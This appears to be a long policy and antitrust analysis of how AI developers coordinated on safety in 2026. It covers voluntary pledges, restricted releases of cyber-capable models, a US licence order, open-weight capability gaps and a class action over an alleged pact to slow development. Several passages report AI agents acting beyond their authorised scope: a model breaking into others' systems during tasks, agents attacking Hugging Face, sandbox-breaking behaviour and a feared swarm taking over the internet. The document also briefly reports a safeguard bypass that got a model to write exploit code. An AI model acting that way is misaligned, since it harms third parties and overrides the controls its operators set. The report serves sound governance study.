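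This could produce the common threshold that the Seoul commitments lack, but it would also let three companies decide which of their competitors' models need testing. The chief executive of Cohere, which wrote the 2022 principles with OpenAI, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Buyers made a similar complaint about the nuclear suppliers, but his comes from a rival supplier and raises questions of antitrust law. The companies could partly address his complaint by letting smaller developers help write the standards.

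Stan notes that the authority's enforcement powers remain undefined, and the published accounts do not mention a power to block the release of a model that fails a test. Without that power, a company could fail a test, publish the result and release its model anyway. A failed test might still deter customers or insurers, but they would then be enforcing the standard instead of the authority. The companies do not appear to have launched the authority by early December 2026.

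### Whether a broken pledge counts as deception

Since these pledges are voluntary, a company that sues a competitor for breaking one is unlikely to win. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices in commerce. To show deception, the FTC must establish that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or how they used it.

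The FTC has long used this law against companies that broke their privacy promises. It has also acted against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor, a voluntary scheme for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States. In principle, it could therefore pursue a broken public pledge about AI safety as deception, even though the pledge was voluntary.

How well this would work depends on the promise. If A tells business customers that outside experts test every model before release, and then releases one that nobody outside has tested, the FTC has a fairly simple case. A promise not to release dangerous models is harder to enforce. The FTC would have to show that the model had crossed a threshold that A wrote and only A had tested for. It would also have to show that the promise mattered to A's customers, who may have wanted the more capable model. If A openly revised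 its policy before the release, as Anthropic did in February, it could argue that it had misled nobody. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, and fines follow only if the company breaks the order.

In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to AI Central, the investigation concerns how the developers disclosed and contained incidents in which their AI agents acted without permission. The investigation could lead to a deception case, but the FTC is not known to have accused any developer of breaking a joint safety pledge.

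The prospect of such a case gives company lawyers a reason to prefer words like "should" and "where appropriate", because commitments worded that way are difficult to breach. It also gives the members of a club a reason to keep their guidelines secret, as the nuclear suppliers did at first. Customers cannot rely on guidelines they have never seen, so developers that broke secret guidelines would face little risk of a deception case.

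California has a more direct remedy in Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they set their thresholds, and to comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

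## Restricted releases of cyber-capable models in 2026

As early as 2019, OpenAI held back a text generator, GPT-2, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. In February it published only the smallest version, which has about 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published an equivalent of the full model in August, six months after OpenAI's first release. They trained it with about $50,000 worth of computing.

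### From Mythos Preview to Gemini 4 Argon

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic also said it did not plan to make a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in a system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, so it probably could not have removed them and kept the model useful.

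Eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, joined at launch, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic chose them and offered up to $100 million in free use. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and in most cases could affect more than 100 million people.

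Anthropic has since loosened the restriction. On 9 June it released a successor in two versions. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, and the general public got Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests). Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to the most capable models instead of waiting for an invitation. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's large business customers can use the November version to scan their code even if they are outside that programme. Anthropic still vets anyone who wants direct use of the less guarded version. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

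OpenAI restricted some functions of GPT-6 Astra rather than the whole model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that on 1 September the company placed Astra at the Critical level for cyber capabilities under its own safety policy, the first of its models to reach that level. Two days later it began offering the model to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen access and relax the safeguards for more users through a programme called Daybreak. In November Anthropic compared Mythos 5.2 with GPT-6 Cyber on a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI appears to have since made a separate version for this work.

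OpenAI withheld its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from the public entirely. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved a release planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Vetting customers would have done little about this problem, because the model could break into someone else's system while doing a task for an honest customer. Anthropic's comparisons, published in November, still used GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's leading model, which suggests that OpenAI had not released the newer one.

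Google's restriction on Gemini 4 Argon was much shorter. When Google announced Argon on 30 September, only members of its Fairwind Program could use it. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* explains that a model able to find and fix flaws is equally useful to attackers, so defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services should have it first. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vets each organisation, limits use to approved teams and forbids members to resell or share their access. By November the programme had 650 partners, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*.

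Argon's restricted period lasted only weeks. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that Google opened the model to developers and to subscribers on plans starting at $20 a month. Google then released a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in the same order. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that defenders got access in late October and paying users from 10 November. Two weeks may be enough to scan a large body of code, but probably not to fix everything the scan finds and distribute the fixes.

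### The licence order of June 2026

The US government imposed a restriction of its own between Anthropic's first restricted release and the other three. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use either model. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. It suspended both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

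Access returned in stages. On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that the company was still coordinating with the government over access for its other Mythos partners, including those abroad. The government therefore kept some influence over who used Mythos 5 after it stopped requiring a licence.

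Anthropic maintained that the order was a mistake. It tested several weaker models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could write the same exploit. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The comparison is relevant because withdrawing Fable 5 could not deny attackers something they could get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in getting Fable 5 back on sale.

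The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the department relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence services that names particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from all countries. In three published opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as outside export control. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

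The order probably made the government's later requests more persuasive, because it showed companies what could happen if they refused. Bove, citing Politico, writes that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. On 26 June, while Anthropic's most advanced models were still suspended, OpenAI accepted a government request, which it could have refused, to release its new GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. It told the government who those partners were and called the restriction a short-term step. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that officials had found capabilities in GPT-5.6 similar to those behind the order against Anthropic.

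Suppose developers A, B and C agree to keep a model of this kind from the public, but C sells access to it. A and B can only complain, but a government with this power could cut off C's foreign customers within hours. The government could do much less if C had published the weights. It also could not order a foreign developer to get an American licence just because that developer had built an equally capable model.

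The power is also poorly targeted. Under the June order, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost access. In practice, both lost access. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. A government that wanted to support a developers' club would do better to define which capabilities and users concern it. Mayer Brown suggests the department could publish technical parameters for the models it considers sensitive, which would at least let companies know in advance when they needed a licence.

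Government backing could also make companies less open with each other. Amazon was a partner in Project Glasswing when its researchers' finding led to the suspension of Anthropic's products. A developer that knows a weakness found by a partner could lead to government action against it has a reason to deny that partner access to its models. Anthropic responded by starting work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging the severity of jailbreaks.

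The draft's criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could already do the same things. A shared scale could stop companies and officials from treating a minor bypass as an emergency, though it would not settle whether a model should be on sale.

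### Agreement, imitation or separate judgement

No public evidence shows that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to restrict their models in 2026. Competitors can act alike without an agreement, which antitrust lawyers call parallel conduct. If three developers each vet security teams before offering them a powerful model, they may have agreed to do so, copied one another, or decided to independently after running their own tests.

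An agreement would probably leave traces such as a common threshold, advance notice of launches, or complaints when a developer released too much. The way Anthropic and OpenAI handled two models is evidence against one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes their advances as among the largest AISI had seen. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but GPT-5.5 was widely available by June. Anthropic did not accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise, and instead cited GPT-5.5's availability as a reason to make its own Fable 5 available.

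Imitation is more plausible in Google's case. Google was one of the first companies to use Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so it knew how Anthropic's programme worked before it released Argon through a similar one. But giving defenders a dangerous tool first is an obvious idea, and Google could have had it independently. Internal documents showing that Google adopted the restriction because Anthropic had done so, before considering Argon's own test results, would be better evidence of imitation than the similarity between the programmes.

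The best explanation for OpenAI's decisions is that it made them independently of other developers. It restricted Astra's cyber functions after the model reached a level defined in OpenAI's own policy, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over a different problem. One test of this explanation is whether OpenAI also restricted a model that reached the same level after competitors had freely released equivalents. If it did, its own assessment of the danger probably drove the decision.

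Pressure from the same government could also lead companies to adopt similar restrictions without discussing them with each other. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, and Droid Life's *Gemini 4 Argon is Here But Not For You* (2026) reports that Google was using the government's voluntary process for early access when it restricted Argon. If developers stopped restricting such models once the government stopped asking, that would suggest their own convictions mattered less. Developers may also have commercial motives. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some warnings about dangerous models are part of the industry's publicity, and a model can seem more impressive when only selected customers may use it.

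The companies most likely restricted their models for a mixture of reasons. Anthropic acted first, with no comparable release to copy, and its decision gave the others an example. By the time Google released Argon, the government had shown that it might intervene if a company did not restrict a model itself. The restrictions had some of the effects of a supplier club, but none of the companies had promised the others that it would continue them.

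### How long restraint can matter

A developer that holds back a model can delay attackers only until another supplier offers one as capable. That supplier may be another closed-model developer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, was a partial substitute for Mythos Preview. If all the leading closed-model developers held back their models, the delay would last until open-weight models caught up. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that two leading open-weight models, both Chinese, were 4 to 7 months behind the most capable closed models on cyber tasks.

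In the first of two comparisons, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might manage to those that usually need ten years' experience in cybersecurity. It then found the closed models with similar scores and counted the months between the release dates. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

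The second comparison used a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for cyber tasks even at release. V4-Pro was therefore probably more than seven months behind the best models on this network, so the headline estimate describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

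The estimate has other limits. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and there were fewer of them than short tasks, so AISI treats their results as weaker evidence. When a model stalled partway through an attack, AISI could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they probably looked slightly weaker than they were. None of the results concern biology or other dangerous subjects.

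Other evaluators reached different conclusions about GLM-5.2. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. These results do not necessarily conflict, since finding a flaw is only one part of an attack, and GLM-5.2 could be nearly as good at that part but still fail to complete a long intrusion.

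The gap seems to be narrowing. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that one full attempt at the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who fails with V4-Pro could afford to try again many times, although repeated attempts would not help with a step that the model cannot do.

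At the same pace, open-weight developers would have caught up with Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether these developers can repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that British and American institutes tested in July, was still far behind the best closed models at exploiting browser flaws. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models in Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, which would be between December 2026 and June 2027.

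Restricting a model's release might itself lengthen the time competitors need to match it. Graphistry suspects that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 partly on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a technique called distillation. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suspicion is unconfirmed. If it is correct, developers who let everyone query their best models are helping competitors copy them. Restricting access would give those competitors fewer outputs to train on, unless they could obtain them through an approved user.

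### The defenders' head start and its critics

Supporters of restricted release want defenders to use the gap to repair their software. AISI calls it "preparation time", when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same capabilities without safeguards. The argument appealed widely in April. The independent software developer Simon Willison, for example, wrote *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026).

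Some evidence suggests that the head start works. By early June the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round of scanning had left fewer and subtler bugs in the Firefox browser. But he said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results on measures of discovery. Firefox evidently still had flaws that only a stronger model could find, so its defenders will probably need another head start whenever models improve substantially.

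The main practical objection is that a short restriction could end before defenders have repaired many of the flaws they found. Anthropic says that people now struggle to verify, report and fix flaws as quickly as its models find them. It also estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools, whereas Glasswing had about 200 partners after its June expansion.

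Supporters can reply that most organisations do not need to find the flaws themselves. If a browser maker with early access repairs its browser, everyone who installs the update is safer. This argument is strong for widely used software with automatic updates, but weaker for a hospital that runs old or custom-built programs, because there may be no Glasswing partner checking them. Developers that agreed on a delay would therefore need to choose early users carefully and allow time for those users' repairs to reach everyone else.

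Critics object that restriction concentrates access among a few companies and countries. All eleven outside partners at Glasswing's launch were American. They included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security services and could use the model before smaller competitors elsewhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that people who cannot get an approved service may turn to unapproved ones that nobody monitors. It cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees were using banned AI tools. It also argues that poorer countries often depend on downloadable models because they lack the computing power to train their own.

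This argument is stronger against a permanent ban on open weights than against a delay of a few months. The survey concerned ordinary workplace tools, and an employee who uses a forbidden chatbot is much less dangerous than an attacker with a model like Mythos Preview. The paper also accepts that monitored and subsidised access can keep more users visible to auditors. Glasswing offers something similar through vetting and free credits, although a company decides who receives them.

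Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about concentration by including organisations abroad and letting more security teams apply. It is harder to answer Woodward and Rogoyski's argument that countries without their own leading developers cannot rely on access that another government can withdraw. After the June order, customers abroad lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours but kept Anthropic's older models. At the end of the month, some American organisations had Mythos 5 back, while Anthropic was still discussing its foreign partners' access with the US government.

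## The September 2026 proposal to slow together, and antitrust law

The companies that restricted their models in 2026 seem to have decided separately, and each could change its mind without asking the others. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by the AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, had proposed a way to coordinate such decisions in five steps. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development. The other developers are told of the failure and pause related work. The developers then study the capability and put safety precautions in place. They resume only once they meet set safety thresholds.

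Suppose developer A finds in testing that its new model can break into company networks unaided. A stops work on the model, and B and C stop work on similar ones, even if theirs have not failed a test. The usual objection to pausing alone is that competitors can use the time to overtake, which B and C can't do under this scheme. The scheme goes further than an agreement to withhold finished models, because it also stops research.

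Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes the developers pause. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In the second, the developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions, which would make them a supplier club. In the third, a single auditor tests all their models, and they agree to pause if any one of them fails. In the strictest, the law requires testing and pausing. Alaga and Schuett thought the idea promising but warned that developers would have to avoid breaking antitrust law. In September 2026, four customers sued the leading American developers over an alleged agreement to slow down.

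### From the employees' letter to Amodei's essay

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. They argued that every company and country faced pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

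The signatories disagreed about what should follow. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, preferred that the developers design voluntary mechanisms before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

On 12 September, Amodei publicly called for developers to coordinate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing their planned standards authority in private, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for companies to improve their models more slowly. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build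 their successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

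Only the coordination among developers requires competitors to agree. Holland & Knight, a law firm, suggests they might agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that exploited software flaws at a certain success rate would have to meet specified safety requirements before its developer could train it further or deploy it. The developers could also limit the computing power used for training, or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei knew coordination would raise antitrust problems. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes his suggestion that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

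His rivals replied the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. At 12:30 p.m. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

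Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he compared this work to airlines' cooperation on safety. Business Today reports that he thought the three companies could cooperate in this way without a waiver.

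### The class action

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription to these services since 12 September. They allege that the four companies agreed to limit how fast they improve their competing products, which would make the subscriptions worth less. They seek damages, which antitrust law triples, and an order against joint limits on the speed of development, computing power or release dates. The order would still let each company decide on its own to slow down.

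The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs date the coordination from the July letter. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs also argue that the request for a waiver showed the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one showed intent.

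The statements are on record, and Lehane has confirmed that three of the companies held talks. But nobody has shown that the four agreed on a limit to the pace of development, or that any of them slowed because another had promised to. The published accounts of the talks do not mention SpaceXAI. OpenAI paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face, but it had an obvious reason of its own. The July letter is particularly weak evidence because it was addressed to the government. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that competitors do not break antitrust law by jointly asking for legislation, even legislation that would restrict competition.

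The plaintiffs also have to show that they were harmed. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent ruling against consumers who claimed that Google's agreements to be the default search engine had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers would likewise have to show which improvements they would have received sooner. They sued six days after the essay appeared, which left little time for a slowdown to affect anyone. An order against future conduct would be easier to get because they need only show a threatened injury.

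On 8 November, Legal 500 still described the case as a proposed class action. No court is known to have ruled on the claims by early December.

### What counts as an agreement

The plaintiffs rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. The agreement need not be signed or enforceable. The Supreme Court's usual test, from a 1984 case, is whether the parties had a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Informality, which makes clubs convenient for states, therefore does not protect companies. If three developers decide together over dinner that none of them will release a certain model before March, they have made an agreement under the Act.

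Courts can also infer an agreement that nobody stated. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of a chain of Texas cinemas sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. He demanded that they stop cheaper cinemas from charging low prices for later showings of their films. There was no evidence that the distributors had discussed the letter, but each knew the others had received it, and they largely complied. The Supreme Court held that it was enough that they knew they were being invited to act together and then took part.

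An essay that asks rivals to slow down is also an invitation, and each rival knows that the others have received it. But the letter to the distributors in Texas set specific terms, and they did what it asked. Amodei's essay does not say by how much each company should slow down, and Hassabis said that the details were unsettled. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but it would be hard to identify what that committed SpaceXAI to. The plaintiffs would have a much better case if they obtained records from the private talks showing that the companies had discussed launch dates or the size of training runs.

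Parallel conduct is not enough by itself to establish an illegal agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers complained that regional companies had stayed out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege facts suggesting an agreement, because companies often behave alike for their own reasons. Anthropic's and Google's similar programmes for giving defenders early access are therefore lawful if each company decided on its programme separately. A company may also copy a competitor's restraint in the hope that others will do the same.

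The FTC can go somewhat further than private plaintiffs, because it can pursue an invitation that nobody accepts. In 2006 it acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts. The company's chief executive had told investors on a conference call the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC is not known to have treated Amodei's essay as such an invitation. The essay would be an unusual case, because he published his reasons and asked for government involvement.

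### Automatic illegality and the safety defence

If there is an agreement, a court has to decide how closely to examine it. Some agreements are automatically illegal, or illegal "per se", such as those to fix prices, divide up customers, or restrict output for no purpose except to reduce competition. The companies cannot defend such an agreement by showing that it did good. For most other agreements, courts apply the rule of reason and weigh the agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition.

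The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could classify an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction of output, and that any safety justification would then be unlikely to save it. The firm cites a 1990 case about lawyers whom the city of Washington, DC paid to represent poor defendants. The lawyers jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled the boycott automatically illegal, even though higher fees might well have helped the defendants.

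The rule of reason is more lenient, but it does not let a judge weigh safety against competition either. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners, making buildings and bridges dangerous.

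The Supreme Court did not investigate whether this was true, reasoning that Congress had already decided in the Sherman Act that competition serves the public. A court could not accept the defence that competition was harmful in a particular market, and an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the act. The society could take that argument to Congress. The AI subscribers similarly argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

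Safety can still count in an agreement's favor if it makes the market work better. For example, a common safety mark helps buyers who cannot inspect a product themselves, so more of them may buy it. In 1999 the Supreme Court held that a brief look was not enough to condemn a California dental association's limits on advertising, partly because the limits might have protected patients from misleading claims.

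This argument is hard to apply to sensitive models because most of the people at risk are not customers. A bank that buys A's model benefits if A fixes a fault that could expose the bank's data. It gains less if A withholds the ability to break into other companies' networks, and some legitimate customers would have paid for that ability. Withholding it mainly benefits potential victims who never dealt with A, and courts do not ordinarily treat that as a benefit to competition, however large it is.

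### European competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and lists limits on "technical development" as an example. It also covers concerted practices, in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competing, even if they never reach an agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior European Commission official, discussing pricing algorithms in March, said concerted practices or exchanges of information could be enough without an agreement. American developers are subject to these rules when they sell in Europe, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

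In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but agreed not to compete on it. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. An agreement among AI developers would differ in that they would be holding back models that might endanger the public, while the carmakers held back technology that would have protected it. But the case shows that the Commission treats a joint limit on innovation as a serious offence even without price fixing.

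European law has an explicit exemption that the Sherman Act lacks. Companies may restrict competition if their agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. Companies assess for themselves whether they qualify, and must prove it if challenged. Developers who agreed on a test could probably meet these conditions, but if they all agreed to delay their best models, they would struggle to meet the last one because together they might make up most of the market.

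Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield considered these problems in *AI & Antitrust* (2021), mainly under European law. They examined forms of cooperation that AI researchers had suggested, including OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. They concluded that several could conflict with competition law and recommended that companies build in safeguards from the start.

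### Four agreements under the law

Sharing a vulnerability, such as a jailbreak that works on several models, carries the least antitrust risk. Repairing it improves every developer's product, and the companies still compete on price, features and launch dates. A problem would arise only if a developer also shared business information, such as which customers had complained or when its repaired model would go on sale. In April 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reportedly cooperating against Chinese companies that copied their models. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, would not discuss that cooperation but told Semafor that collaboration among AI companies was "something that we monitor" (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

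A shared test is also likely to be lawful. Suppose A, B and C design a test of how well a model exploits software flaws, and each then decides what to do about its own score. Courts usually judge technical standards under the rule of reason, and this one would have the benefit of letting customers and regulators compare models. But competitors can abuse a standard. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited people to join a fire safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipes in its code. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable, even though the association's purpose was safety. If A and B chose a test because C's open-weight models would fail it, C could sue them.

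The test results are also sensitive, because competitors can use an unreleased model's score to judge how good the next product will be. Mayer Brown writes that in recent cases about pricing software, two federal appeals courts focused on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. An independent tester could reduce the antitrust risk by giving each developer only its own result. Publishing results once a model is on sale would also be safer than circulating them privately beforehand.

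Under a shared release threshold, the developers would promise not to release any model that scored above a set level until it had certain safeguards, and so would give up some of their freedom to decide what to sell. They could argue that they had set a minimum standard of quality and would still compete above it. They could also point to the gene synthesis companies' screening protocol, which has drawn no known antitrust challenge. Like that protocol, a threshold that allowed release once a model had adequate safeguards would still let legitimate customers buy. If no available safeguard could satisfy the threshold, it would effectively ban the product.

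A court would probably apply the rule of reason to a threshold that had a technical basis and was open to every developer. The result would be hard to predict, because of *Professional Engineers* and because the main beneficiaries are not customers. An independent body could instead recommend a threshold that each developer could adopt or ignore. This would carry less legal risk, but it would be a weaker agreement because no developer could rely on the others to follow the recommendation.

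A joint delay is the most exposed of the four to an antitrust challenge. If A, B and C all promise to wait ninety days before releasing new models, they stop competing on release dates. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution. The carmakers had begun with joint research, which they presented as a public service, but the department alleged that they had also agreed on when to install the devices so that none would get ahead. They settled without admitting liability and accepted a ban on such agreements. AI developers doing joint safety research could easily end up agreeing on release dates in the same way.

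The three developers would have a better defence if the delay were a necessary part of a lawful project. For example, they could give software makers early access to their models, pool the flaws they find, and hold back general release until the makers have issued fixes. Courts can apply the rule of reason to a restriction that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. The delay could last no longer than the fixes required, and the developers would have to show that separate programmes would not work as well. Showing this would be difficult, because Anthropic and Google have each run their own.

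The same reasoning applies to coordinated pausing. Developers that pause separately under public pressure have made no agreement, and those that pause because a law requires it are obeying the law. The antitrust risk comes from arrangements between these two cases. Using one auditor would keep the developers from seeing each other's results, but they would still have agreed to stop work together. Even a promise by developer A to pause if B and C do the same could count as an offer, which B and C could accept by pausing.

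### Routes to legal certainty

Developers could describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official who oversees antitrust, said on 17 September that any leading developer that wanted a meeting would get one, and that none had asked. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The accounts may refer to different dates or officials.

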